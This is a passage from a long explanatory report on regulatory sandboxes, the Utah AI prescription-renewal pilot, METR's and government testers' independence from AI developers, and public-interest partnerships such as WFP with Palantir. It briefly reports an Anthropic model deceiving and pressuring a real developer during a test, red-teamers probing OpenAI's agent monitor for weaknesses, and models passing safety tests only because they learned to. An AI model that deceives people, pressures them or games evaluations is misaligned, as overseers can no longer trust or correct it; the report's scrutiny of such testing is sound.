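β measures how much sandbox firms differ from their matches at any time, and γ measures what changes after they enter the sandbox. The model adjusts for industry and date, and some versions also adjust for the firm's age and whether it is in London.

Sandbox firms raised money in 17.4% of quarters, compared with 12.8% for their matches, but they already had this advantage before they entered. They raised money in 19.6% of quarters before entry and only 16.2% afterwards. With the adjustments for industry and date, γ was −1.4 percentage points, too small to distinguish from zero. Sandbox firms also had more employees than their matches, but Hellmann and colleagues found no reliable growth in employee numbers after entry.

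The fundraising comparison covered only 38 sandbox firms and 38 matches, so finding no effect is not strong evidence that there was none. The published figures imply a margin of error around the estimated effect, γ, from a fall of about 8 percentage points to a rise of about 6. This range is consistent with an improvement of nearly a third on the pre-entry rate of 19.6% of quarters, but not with one of 50%.

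Sample size explains only part of the disagreement. Hellmann and colleagues also ran their analysis on sandbox firms alone, comparing those already admitted with those admitted later, and got similar results. They think the difference may partly come from how the two studies adjusted for the type of firm. Cornelli and colleagues allowed the effect of entry to vary with a firm's fixed characteristics, while Hellmann and colleagues estimated a single average effect and adjusted for each firm's age over time. Neither approach is obviously wrong, and with so few firms, the choice between them could easily affect the result.

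### Selection, endorsement or learning

Sandbox firms could do better than others for three reasons. They may be stronger to begin with, either because the FCA selects stronger firms or because stronger firms apply. Investors may take admission as an endorsement. The firms may also learn something useful, such as how to obtain a licence. If selection is the reason, sandbox firms should do better than others both before and after they enter, as Hellmann and colleagues found. Endorsement and learning should both lead to an improvement after entry, as Cornelli and colleagues found.

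An earlier version of that study, the working paper *Regulatory sandboxes and fintech funding* (2020), contains some evidence for both. Smaller and younger firms gained the most from entering the sandbox, and firms that entered attracted more first-time investors and a larger share of investors from abroad. These investors know the least about British start-ups, so they have the most reason to rely on the regulator's judgement. But firms whose chief executive had a background in financial law gained less, which suggests the FCA's guidance helped people who didn't already know the rules.

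Hellmann and colleagues quote a 2018 Deloitte report in which firms said that acceptance into the FCA's sandbox had raised their credibility with investors and customers, even though the FCA had stressed that it does not "pick winners". If the FCA was selecting better firms, investors had reason to take notice of acceptance. But they would be wrong to think that the test had made a firm better or shown its product to be safe.

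Hellmann and colleagues also looked at firms that never entered the sandbox. Two to three quarters after a firm joined, more start-ups appeared in its industry, and after a year more of the industry's existing start-ups raised money. The researchers suggest that other firms imitate what the regulator has accepted. They give the example of a crowdfunding platform that agreed with the FCA to let investors certify themselves through short online tutorials and quizzes, after which other platforms could expect the regulator to accept the same approach.

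This is the best sign in either study that a sandbox can produce more widely useful knowledge. It is still tentative, because only a few of the several time gaps tested gave significant results. A growing industry might also explain the pattern, by attracting both sandbox applicants and new firms. If the quizzes turned out to protect investors badly, that weakness would spread by imitation too.

Neither study measured whether customers were safer. Cornelli and colleagues found that sandbox firms were more likely to survive and to file patents, but a firm can survive, innovate and raise money while selling a product that harms people. To learn whether its sandbox protects the public, a regulator would have to count complaints, losses and injuries among the customers of sandbox firms and compare them with those at firms outside it.

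### What Utah has learned about AI prescriptions

Utah signed its first agreement in December 2024 with ElizaChat, the maker of an AI app for teenagers' mental wellness. If the app strayed into conversations that require a therapist's licence, the company had 30 days to fix the problem. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Chatbots in Check*, the agreement helped to shape HB 452, a Utah statute on mental health chatbots, as did discussions between the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy and interested groups. Slides that the office showed to legislators list the signed agreement alongside legislation it was already drafting, so negotiating the terms probably influenced the law more than anything the app did in use.

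The Doctronic pilot has published results. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports on its first five months. For every 1,000 requests, the percentages work out as follows, though the real number of patients was small:

| The AI's decision | What doctors thought |
|---|---|
| Renew: 720 | First doctor agreed in 655 cases and wanted more information in 65 |
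| | First or second doctor agreed in 698 cases, leaving 22 |
| Refer to a doctor: 280 | Referral appropriate in 193 cases, overcautious in 87 |

The referrals are reassuring, since a new system should be cautious. The 97% agreement rate after a second opinion is less impressive than it looks. The second doctor appears to have reviewed only the cases that the first had questioned, and not the 655 that the first had accepted, so the second review could only raise the rate.

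The reviewing doctors also worked for Doctronic, although the state has begun an independent review. The doctors judged each renewal on the information the AI had gathered, so they could have missed anything it failed to ask about. There is also no comparison group, so it is unclear whether two ordinary doctors reviewing the same requests would agree more or less often than 91% of the time.

After about three months, Utah's AI office had received no reports of serious safety incidents. It acknowledged that it had no robust evidence of benefit, because it had left most of the work of measuring it for later phases. An outside team that tried to misuse the system found possible weaknesses, but the office judged that the safeguards made harm to typical users unlikely.

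### The medical board's objection

Meanwhile, in a letter of 20 April, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) recommended suspending the arrangement immediately. It argued that each renewal calls for clinical judgement about doses, side effects and new drug interactions. It also complained that it had learned of the agreement only once the service was live. The parties had signed in October, so the state had had more than two months to tell the board.

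The state refused the next day. In its *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), the Utah Department of Commerce said that doctors were still checking every renewal, that medical professionals had reviewed the plan before launch, and that the state had no interest in any company's finances. It called the pilot "a controlled test". The pilot is controlled in that the state limits and supervises it, but it has no control group.

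Two weeks later, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) proposed taking flecainide, a drug for irregular heartbeats, off the list. It also proposed that patients on certain blood thinners answer questions about bleeding before each renewal and see a doctor after about 90 days. Doctronic would have to delete a term of service stating that it "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice", and its cap on damages, which could be as low as $200, would no longer apply to claims about renewals.

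The hardest question was access to medical records. Doctronic checks a database of prescriptions, which does not reliably include recent blood tests or doctors' notes. In its memorandum, the office acknowledged that this gap matters most in long-term illness, which is what the pilot covers. But it rejected a rule that would have required patients either to share their records or to have a free video appointment, because roughly 22% of adults in Utah have no regular primary care provider and it feared excluding the people who might benefit most. Instead, it proposed encouraging patients to do one or the other and recording why any of them refused.

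These corrections are useful if Utah adopted them, but few seem to have come from the pilot's data. Members of the state's medical and pharmacy boards had publicly raised the concerns about particular drugs, and officials found the malpractice clause by reading Doctronic's website. Both could have happened before the first patient signed up.

By October, the companies Legion, Nolla and August AI also had pilots in the wider experiment, and the health systems Intermountain and University of Utah Health had signed on, according to *Utah's AI physician experiment expands* (Bruce, 2026).

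### Two British schemes

The UK's Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) uses its sandbox, the AI Airlock, mainly to test its own rules. The sandbox examines how well existing regulation works for AI medical devices, such as software that writes clinical notes or helps to diagnose cancer. It has completed two phases, which involved 11 innovators and seven regulatory problems, according to MHRA's *AI Airlock*.

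According to the MHRA's *AI Airlock Sandbox Phase 2 Case Study Report*, the regulator helped define the questions and advised on methods, but the companies ran all the tests and analysed the results themselves. That may be acceptable for finding out where a rule is confusing, because companies know which rules confuse them, but it would be a poor way to establish that a device is safe. A hospital that sees "AI Airlock participant" in a brochure should conclude only that the device raised an interesting regulatory question.

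The Airlock's known influence so far is on regulatory advice. The MHRA has passed the Airlock's findings to a national commission that is advising the regulator on a new framework for AI in healthcare, according to MHRA's *How the AI Airlock is charting a path for regulating AI* (2025). MHRA's *AI Airlock Sandbox Phase 2 Programme Report* recommends changes to regulation but carries a notice that it is not formal guidance. The regulator also commissioned an independent evaluation of the Airlock. The other schemes described here have not yet published independent evaluations.

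The FCA now has a separate scheme for AI, called AI Live Testing. Digital Watch's *FCA launches AI Live Testing for UK financial firms* lists the banks NatWest, Monzo and Santander among the first participants, which explored uses such as financial advice and handling complaints. A second group began testing in April 2026 and was due to finish by the end of the year. The FCA plans to publish its evaluation in the first quarter of 2027, so nobody can yet attribute a rule change to the tests.

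Admission to a sandbox probably means less to a bank like NatWest than to an unknown start-up. Customers already know the bank, and in the study by Cornelli and colleagues the smaller, younger firms gained most. A large bank may care more about hearing early what the regulator expects.

### Can a regulator both coach and judge?

The main objection to sandboxes is that a regulator that has helped a firm prepare will find it hard to judge the firm afterwards. Its officials have given advice, defended the scheme in public and perhaps promised politicians a success, so if the product fails, the failure is partly theirs. The EU's law adds to the difficulty by requiring regulators to use their discretion in sandbox projects "with the objective of supporting innovation".

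Utah's memorandum shows how such pressure can work without anyone being dishonest. The office preferred the milder rule on medical records partly because it expected the value of the pilot's data to outweigh the remaining risk. This is a reasonable argument for a research programme, but it also gives the regulator a reason to keep the product running that is separate from whether the product is good for patients.

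Critics also worry that a product may change after it is adopted. Michelle Mello, a health policy researcher at Stanford, warned of "scope creep", in which a company significantly changes a product without facing the same scrutiny again (TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* summarises the argument). Doctronic's founders have told Fierce Healthcare that they can tune the system to approve more renewals and that they hope to add new drugs. Both changes might help patients, but the results from the first five months would no longer describe the product.

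Defenders reply that a regulator cannot write sensible rules for products it has never seen in use. Without the pilot, Utah would have no figures on how often doctors accept an AI's renewals, and it would have to either ban the practice or wait for companies to try it with less supervision. Utah can also cancel the agreement at any time, which is a stronger power than many regulators have over a product already on the market.

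Regulators can learn from sandboxes, as their defenders say, but what they learn depends on the design. The Airlock can reveal an unclear rule without measuring patients' health. But Utah wants to know whether software can safely do a doctor's job, and for that it needs a comparison with ordinary renewals, reviewers whom Doctronic does not employ, and many more than 250 patients. Eric Bressman, a doctor at the University of Pennsylvania, has proposed instead that AI systems that act like clinicians should have to meet a common licensing standard. A licence would at least be an openly declared seal of approval, and patients could ask what a system had to do to earn it.

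Utah has since set up a joint working group with the medical board. The dispute may be the most useful part of the pilot so far, because it led doctors, pharmacists and officials to examine the drug list and the small print. Arguably, nobody would have looked so closely at a hypothetical product. But patients were already using this one, and the state kept it running although the board had asked for a suspension during the talks.

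## How independent is government and non-profit safety testing of AI models?

Utah can end Doctronic's pilot at any time, but most outside bodies that test advanced AI models for dangerous abilities or behaviour have no such power over a developer. They work under voluntary agreements, so the developer decides what they see and often has a say in what they publish. They can still reach conclusions that developers dislike. In November 2026 METR, the non-profit that ran the experiments on AI and programmers, publicly disputed part of what Anthropic said about its own research. Government testers depend on companies in the same way, and they also answer to politicians.

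### What an agreement covers

A testing agreement has to specify which version of a model the tester receives. Developers keep adjusting a model and its safeguards until release, so a result for an early version may not hold for the version customers get. The developer's staff may also be using a stronger, unreleased model. According to the publication list in METR's *Updates*, METR argued in January 2025 that models can be dangerous before public release and that testing them just before release does not adequately manage the risk.

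The time allowed matters because rare faults are hard to find. Suppose a safeguard fails once in every 1,000 attempts to get round it. A tester with time for 500 attempts has only a 39% chance of seeing even one failure:

1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 0.39

If one in 1,000 attempts to make a model misbehave succeeds, testers would need about 3,000 attempts to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one success. If the public made a million such attempts, about 1,000 would succeed. Deeper access can partly make up for a short test. For instance, a tester who can read a model's step-by-step reasoning may notice that it came close to misbehaving.

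Testers also promise secrecy. METR (2026) sorts information into six levels of confidentiality. At the strictest level, only the researchers directly involved know about an unreleased model or which developer made it, and they refer to it by a codename. This protects the developer's plans, but fewer colleagues can check the work.

Companies' rights over publication vary a good deal. Some of METR's earlier agreements required it to submit reports for a company's approval. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes an arrangement with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI in which none of the companies had the right to approve the final report. Each gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their unedited reasoning, and to a wide range of non-public information about how staff used and monitored the models.

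However, any of the four companies could have withdrawn silently any time before it approved the use of its non-public information. If a fifth company had joined and dropped out after a bad result, readers would not know, just as they would not know about a supplier's unpublished pilots. METR also mentioned redactions (passages removed at a company's request) only where it considered them highly relevant to its conclusions about risk. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant, and it avoided inviting comparisons between the companies.

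METR disclosed all of this itself and stood by its conclusions. The exercise was not tied to any product launch, so a bad result would not have delayed one.

### Two governments and a non-profit

The US Commerce Department's testing centre, now called CAISI, began in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute. In August 2024 it signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic for access to major new models before and after their release. The UK founded its own AI Safety Institute in 2023 and renamed it the AI Security Institute in 2025.

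During one of the UK institute's safety tests, an Anthropic model tried to deceive and pressure a real software developer who was not part of the test, according to a summary on the AI news site that published Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The institute said its investigations had found no evidence of real-world harm. That may well be right, but the institute was investigating its own test, and an outside inquiry would have been more credible.

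METR is a private non-profit with links to the US and UK governments. It belongs to a consortium set up by the US institute, works with the UK institute and gives technical help to the European AI Office. It has run pilot risk assessments with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon. METR says these companies have also given it access to models and tokens, the units used to bill for model use. In the six months to August 2026 it raised about $71 million in commitments. With that much money it can afford to refuse fees from companies, but it still needs their permission to see an unreleased model.

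### METR at Anthropic

From 12 August to 29 October 2026, METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff working at Anthropic. They wanted to know how much AI was speeding up the company's development of new AI. If models do much of the work of building their successors, AI abilities may grow faster than anyone can check them for danger.

Bot Mutiny reports that the team held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and use of AI. METR took no payment but accepted free tokens, which it used mostly to analyse data. Under the guideline on trial protocols that treats free products as financial support, the tokens would count as a small contribution from the company.

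Anthropic could decline individual requests from METR. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR neither asked for nor received the unreleased models. METR therefore studied the company's records and staff rather than testing a model.

In October, while the work was under way, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced a closer arrangement that would give a METR team "employee-like access". 春夏冬 (2026) reported in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* that the team has six members, with company hardware and a place to work, and that Anthropic has no veto over publication of the team's risk analysis.

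METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) on 5 November. Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised by a figure closer to 1.3 or 3 times.

Part of the evidence was a score that combines many benchmarks. On this score, Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. The interval covers only uncertainty about each model's score. Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and the figure fell to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. Anthropic's slow progress before late 2025 may also have made the later increase look larger than it was.

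METR was confident that faster growth in computing power had not caused the acceleration. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration by October, but said this was very uncertain. Anthropic's staff had no agreed view. In informal polls, their average estimate was that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work, which METR treated as very loose evidence. Staff can set up experiments much faster but still have to wait for training runs, and many of the experiments may produce nothing useful.

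### Where METR and Anthropic disagreed

Anthropic had described the speed-up in a risk report in August. In the public version, it acknowledged a significant gain in speed from AI but put it at less than a doubling. METR read the private version, which was less definite. According to Brinsa, Anthropic's central estimate in that version was just below a doubling. The company thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but considered it plausible that speed had more than doubled.

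METR used the private figures to calculate that one of the company's leading indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. The published wording was not false, and it is partly defensible because Anthropic believed its estimate was too high. But a difference of 0.03 means little when such estimates can be wrong by half or more. Readers of the public version would have been more confident than Anthropic was.

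The difference in wording matters because Anthropic's safety policy has an early warning threshold for faster AI research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's models of 15 July were low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. Ajeya Cotra, a METR researcher, went further and wrote that the threshold for "dramatic acceleration" appeared to have been crossed (quoted in Mowshowitz, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, 2026).

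On 10 November, five days after METR published, Anthropic said in an amended securities filing that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress. The company said it based this conclusion on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, rather than on what it had observed from current ones. METR's work may have influenced the decision, but the dates alone do not show that it did.

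### What Anthropic removed

METR had sole control of its methods and conclusions. Anthropic could redact any non-public information, but METR had the right to tell readers when Anthropic had done so and whether a finding depended heavily on the redacted material. According to METR, Anthropic removed "a majority of the evidence we found most informative".

METR published a table of what it could and could not discuss. The material it could not discuss included important intermediate measurements, estimates of how much Anthropic's training methods had improved, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Anthropic said the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could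 show other companies how to progress faster.

This is a serious argument, since a report that warns about fast progress should not help everyone else speed up. But the same redactions protect Anthropic's lead over its competitors, and an outsider cannot tell which motive led to a particular deletion. METR recorded the company's reason without endorsing it. A year earlier, Anthropic had shared redacted and unredacted drafts of a report on the risk of sabotage by its models, and METR (2025) judged the redactions justified on balance.

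The redactions limit what the public can conclude. Someone who has only the published benchmark analysis could reasonably believe either that progress had sped up by a tenth or that it had almost tripled. METR concluded that it had roughly doubled, partly because of evidence it could not show. Readers therefore have to trust METR's judgement, by its own account "much more than would be ideal". Even the full evidence would have left room for disagreement, because METR found that much of it had several plausible interpretations.

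Anthropic also limited the questions METR could answer. The original plan included a check of how the company divided its computing power between making models more capable and making them safer. Bot Mutiny reports that Anthropic dropped this check midway, before METR had reached any conclusion about it, so nobody outside the company can know whether the result would have been reassuring. This may be the most important limit on the assessment, because a cancelled check produces no finding at all, not even one with visible redactions.

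METR's independence at Anthropic was therefore uneven. It could choose its methods and publish its verdict without the company's consent, but it could not freely choose its questions or show its evidence. An unwelcome verdict did become public, which counts in the arrangement's favour. But that verdict was not clearly bad for business, since investors may like a company that improves its models twice as fast as before. A finding that damaged both Anthropic's reputation for safety and its sales would be a harder test of the arrangement.

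Mowshowitz, a commentator on AI, would have preferred fewer redactions but accepted them as necessary for getting the report at all. He also supported a proposal that Congress subpoena Anthropic. A committee that could demand the full evidence would not have to rely on METR's judgement or the company's goodwill. But it would need expert staff to interpret the evidence, and it could leak commercial secrets.

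### How much does METR depend on the companies?

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks. Gyges (2026) answered in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR was neither independent enough nor large enough for that role, and that Anthropic could revoke any authority METR had.

METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of those employees. Gyges argued that METR would probably have to step aside if its staff had to be as independent of Anthropic as auditors legally must be of their clients. In the Anthropic assessment, one team member had discussed a job with the company, received an offer and declined it. METR disclosed this and had that person's work reviewed by a colleague who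 had no such conflict. A careful auditor would do roughly the same, although an audit firm might have removed the person from the team.

Gyges wrote before METR published its November findings, which make it hard to argue that personal ties kept METR from criticising Anthropic. The objection about authority still stands, because a bank cannot turn away its supervisors, whereas METR acknowledged that its willingness to criticise redactions could affect its future access to companies. In its report on the four-company pilot, METR said that the need for good working relationships had influenced the pilot's design and smaller decisions, such as which redactions to challenge.

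METR could also be biased in the other direction. Its mission is to inform the public about the risks of AI, and it raised its $71 million partly to track AI systems that help improve themselves. Evidence that this is happening quickly makes METR's work look more urgent. There is no sign that this incentive influenced the November estimate, and according to Mowshowitz the team had not expected a substantial acceleration. Still, readers who cannot see the evidence must trust that METR resisted pressure from both sides.

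Even complete independence would not solve every problem. Writing in a personal capacity, Cotra (2026) argued in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that it is premature to talk of "verifying" and "auditing". Unlike accountants, who can check a company's books against settled rules, auditors of AI systems have no settled method for measuring whether a system might try to escape human control, and companies do not make standardised claims that an auditor could confirm or refute. A model may also do well on a safety benchmark only because it learned in training to do well on such tests. On this view, publishing the evidence matters more than choosing a respected auditor, because the methods can improve only if other researchers can criticise them.

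### What outside testing has changed

Outside testers have been most successful at finding specific weaknesses that a company can fix. In September 2025 OpenAI reported that the US centre had found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, which the company fixed within one business day. OpenAI also said that reports from the UK institute had led to further fixes.

In 2026 a researcher from METR and one from Redwood Research, both AI safety non-profits, spent three weeks trying to defeat the system OpenAI uses to monitor AI agents inside the company. They found several new weaknesses. OpenAI says it has patched those that affected the working system, but METR has not verified this, according to Bot Mutiny. Earlier that year, a METR researcher spent three weeks on a similar exercise at Anthropic and also found new weaknesses.

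Companies have good reasons to welcome this kind of work. Fixing a security flaw is a small burden compared with the damage the flaw could do, and the company can publicise the repair. A finding that a model is too dangerous to release would hurt the company much more, and none of these cases delayed a release.

METR's review of an earlier Anthropic risk report, from February 2026, shows how timing can reduce a review's influence. Anthropic's report argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from its Claude Opus 4.6 model automating research and development. METR (2026) found the evidence inadequate. Anthropic had relied on a small staff survey with coarse questions, and had counted a missing answer as a negative one when summarising the results. METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion on this evidence alone. But it agreed that the risk was very low, largely because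 of evidence that had appeared since the model's release, including the lack of public reports of the model automating any important field.

The review came out in May, when customers already had the model, so it could not have delayed the launch. It may have improved the report, since METR updated its review to match the revisions it expected Anthropic to make. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* adds that Anthropic's argument relied substantially on non-public evidence, and that METR did not assess whether leaving that evidence out was appropriate.

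A developer can easily quote a review like this selectively. Anthropic could truthfully say that METR agreed with its conclusion and leave out that METR found its evidence inadequate. A system card, the document in which a developer describes the tests it ran on a new model, can also omit such details. A customer who learns only that METR tested a model doesn't know how long the test lasted or what METR thought of the result. METR evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 before their release in 2026 and published a summary of each evaluation, which is more useful than a mention of METR's name.

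### Auditors that the companies hire

The US government's framework for testing AI models' hacking ability came from an executive order of 2 June 2026. The tests are meant to come before a model's wider release, but Stanciuc reports that the government can only invite developers to take part, so a developer that expects a bad result can decline. The framework was still secret in September.

In September SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic signed a White House accord with four broad commitments and no dates. They have since agreed to a timetable, described in Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*:

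| Date | What each company has promised |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety |
| | Hire an external auditor |
| | Say how and when it will introduce technical safety controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Adopt its own minimum standards for them |
| | Aim for an independent board committee to meet and review compliance |

The pledges are voluntary and set no deadline for the auditors to finish. The companies choose their own auditors, as public companies do for financial audits, but the law requires financial audits and outside bodies set the accounting rules. The AI companies will write their own minimum standards, which are due a month after the deadline for hiring auditors. An auditor hired in December might therefore help write the standards and then check the company against them. This would repeat the problem with sandboxes, where the regulator both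 advises companies and judges them.

A company might still choose a demanding auditor, because a respected one does more for its reputation. Anthropic is working with METR, SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture, and has held early discussions with Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. It says that evaluators should not hold equity in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally. These criteria are sensible, but Anthropic itself applies them to its own auditors. A developer less interested in scrutiny could meet the December deadline by hiring a firm that asks few questions.

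### Testers who report to the White House

Government testers could avoid the problem of a company choosing and paying its own auditor, but they need protection from interference by their own government. CAISSI began reporting informally to a White House office after months of White House involvement, as described in PBS News' *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety* (2026).

Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relays a 12 October report by the news site The Information that the administration was planning to move three senior CAISSI officials to the White House. They would report to Michael Kratsios, who directs the Office of Science and Technology Policy, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. About six months earlier, the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, had invited Kratsios and Cairncross to help manage CAISSI. A White House official told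 The Information of coordination problems, but Reuters could not immediately reach the White House or the Commerce Department for comment.

That explanation is plausible, because tests of hacking ability concern the Commerce Department, the intelligence agencies and the White House's own cyber staff, and a small centre like CAISI may struggle to coordinate them all. CAISI was never fully independent of politics either, since it belongs to the Commerce Department, which is run by a cabinet member.

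But closer supervision gives officials with other aims more influence over the tests. Kratsios also attended the meeting at which the administration agreed on the December and January dates with the six companies. An official who wants those companies to keep cooperating, or to stay ahead of foreign competitors, has a reason to prefer mild results, though the same official might prefer harsh ones during a dispute with one of the companies. There is no public evidence that anyone at the White House has changed a CAISSI result.

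Such evidence would be hard to find because, according to ABC News, CAISSI has stopped publishing its research. When Anthropic cancelled a check and removed evidence, METR could tell the public. If the White House did the same in a CAISSI test, the public would probably find out only through a leak.

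## What does a public name add to a company's programme?

METR and CAISSI run tests, but other public-interest bodies join a company's AI programme without testing anything, or leave the testing until the programme is under way. They mainly contribute a trusted name and access to many people, such as a union's members or a country's pupils. The Gates Foundation's name helped Horizon 1000 in this way, since OpenAI announced the programme before the results of the Kenyan trial were public.

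### How a reputation passes to a company

The process usually starts with a joint announcement. In 2019, the World Food Programme (WFP), the United Nations' food aid agency, and the American data company Palantir announced their partnership in WFP's *Palantir and WFP partner to help transform global humanitarian delivery*. WFP's director said the work would save time and money, and Palantir's chief executive, Alexander Karp, praised WFP's mission and leadership. Readers learned that an agency feeding 90 million people had chosen Palantir, and many would assume that someone had checked the company first.

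The partner's name and logo then appear in places that the partner doesn't control. Tableau, another of WFP's software suppliers, has a page for potential customers titled *UN World Food Programme promotes organization-wide data literacy to advance food security*. In *The Future Starts in This Room*, a newsletter for educators, OpenAI describes Estonia as having "the only high school deployment in the world" of a ChatGPT version adapted to national teaching and culture. A salesperson can repeat that to the next education ministry, and a lobbyist could mention a partnership with a teachers' union to legislators considering limits on chatbots in schools.

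A public-interest partner has reasons to keep its criticism quiet. It has told its members or donors that the programme is a good idea, and it may depend on the company for free software or a grant. Even METR, whose job includes criticising companies, acknowledged that its need for good relations with them affected which redactions it challenged. A union or an aid agency has other work to do, and may have nobody on its staff who could find a fault in the product.

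### A union's training academy

In July 2025 the American Federation of Teachers (AFT), a large US union, announced a National Academy for AI Instruction with Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic. The companies pledged $23 million over five years (Klein, 2025, *Microsoft, OpenAI Partner With AFT to Train Teachers on AI*). Microsoft pledged $12.5 million, Anthropic $500,000 and OpenAI $10 million, including $2 million in technical resources rather than cash (Particle.news, *Teachers’ Union and Tech Giants Launch $23 Million AI Academy*). Anthropic appeared in the announcement alongside the other two companies while contributing about 2% of the total.

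The academy offers teachers free workshops and online courses that count towards their continuing education. It planned to start at the headquarters of the AFT's local union in New York City and then expand across the country. K-12 Dive reports a target of more than 400,000 teachers by 2030, about one in ten in the United States. At that scale, company funding would come to less than $58 per teacher, which is very little for a training programme but could be a cheap way for the companies to reach future users.

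The partners' stated aim was to fill a gap in AI training and to "put teachers in the driver's seat" (THE Journal's *New National Academy for AI Instruction to Provide Free AI Training* (2025)). But the target is only a number of teachers trained, so the academy could meet it without anyone finding out whether teachers had become better at choosing when to use AI, or whether their pupils had learned more. If a course had more applicants than places, the academy could allocate the places by lottery and, a term later, compare the applicants who got places with those who didn't. A useful test would include some tasks where teachers should choose not to use the chatbot.

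The commitments reported at the launch were money, courses and a building. The launch terms did not require any company to change a product, though teachers may since have influenced the companies' products.

### Food aid and Palantir

WFP's work with Palantir began with a pilot in 2017. The 2019 agreement brought in Foundry, Palantir's platform for combining and analysing an organisation's data, to make food deliveries cheaper. Statewatch's *New UN deal with data mining firm Palantir raises protection concerns* quotes an IRIN News report that valued the deal at $45 million over five years. Palantir provided this free of charge, although WFP paid the company $2.5 million for related support between 2017 and 2024, according to Global Digital Justice Forum's *Drop Palantir* (2026), an open letter from campaigners.

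The announcement did include some evidence of benefit. WFP said that Optimus, a planning tool that the pilot had supported, had already saved more than $30 million and cut the cost of food baskets in Iraq by over 10%. Optimus calculates which foods to buy, and where, to provide enough nutrition at the lowest cost. But *UN World Food Programme*, a journal article with case studies from Iraq, South Sudan and the pandemic, treats it as a separate tool from DOTS, the data system that WFP built on Foundry. The savings from Optimus are therefore weak evidence of what Foundry added, or of whether a different platform would have done as well.

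The later figures are also hard to attribute. In the WFP article *WFP and Palantir partner to tackle Covid-19 and world hunger*, Matak credited "organizations like Palantir" with helping to save enough money to feed 2 million more people for a year. Tableau's customer page also reports savings that feed an extra 2 million people for a year, but attributes them to a "data culture" across WFP. These may well be the same savings, in which case each supplier can use the whole amount in its publicity.

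Critics objected immediately. In February 2019, more than 60 organisations and individuals signed Responsible Data's *Open Letter to WFP re* (2019). WFP had said that Palantir would have no access to its data, but they replied that even data without names can identify people once someone combines enough of it. They also warned that leaving Palantir could become very expensive. Some of their requests can be compared with what campaigners and a leaked audit have reported since:

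| Request in 2019 | Reported since |
|---|---|
| Publish the agreement | Campaigners still had no access to the contract in 2026 |
| Set up an independent review panel | Campaigners were again asking for an independent review in 2026 |
| Limit Palantir's use of what it learns from WFP's data | A 2020 legal audit reportedly questioned wording that let Palantir use data to improve performance |
| Agree how to end the partnership | A leaked audit of August 2025 found no "clearly defined exit strategy" |

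In July 2019, five months after the letter, WFP approved the recruitment of a data protection officer. An internal audit by the World Food Programme (2020) recorded the approval, but also found that WFP had no programme for managing privacy and security at outside suppliers. The timing suggests the critics might have had some influence, though WFP may have planned the post anyway.

According to the Global Digital Justice Forum, WFP renewed the partnership in July 2026 for another five years, despite the 2025 audit. However, Kimery (2026), in *UN moves to renew Palantir deal despite unresolved privacy, governance risks*, reported in August that WFP was still preparing for the renewal. Martin and Tsui, in *Undoing Platform Humanitarianism*, take the partnership's survival as a sign that objections from the public and from other aid workers cannot stop such deals. The objections did not stop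 this deal, but one case is not enough to show that they cannot stop others.

WFP has also had to defend Palantir's software. A senior official told a UN committee that no personal information about people receiving aid passed through it. Campaigners responded that WFP's reporting lists DOTS among the applications used with SCOPE, its system for managing information about those people. Both could be right, because DOTS might use only totals. Privacy International's *World Food Programme expand Palantir partnership* describes the data about recipients as "in aggregate form". Outsiders can't check this without seeing the contract and a description of how the data move.

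A company's reputation can also affect its partner's. Palantir's customers include the US military and immigration enforcement, and some of the people WFP feeds have reason to fear both. In May 2026 a data breach affected 600,000 households in Gaza. WFP said the breach was unrelated to Palantir's software, but campaigners still cited the breach in *Tell the UN World Food Programme* (2026), their petition against renewing the deal.

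### Estonia's schools

Estonia got more in return for the use of its name. Its AI Leap programme, announced in February 2025, was to give 20,000 upper secondary students and 3,000 teachers access to AI tools from that September (Euronews, 2025). The government wanted to prepare young people for an economy that uses AI. The president's digital advisory board, the education ministry and the founders of the technology companies Skype and Wise supported the programme, according to Eurydice's *Estonia*. *Estonia Expands AI in Schools With ChatGPT Edu Rollout* (2025) puts the budget at €3.2 million, rising to €6 million in 2026.

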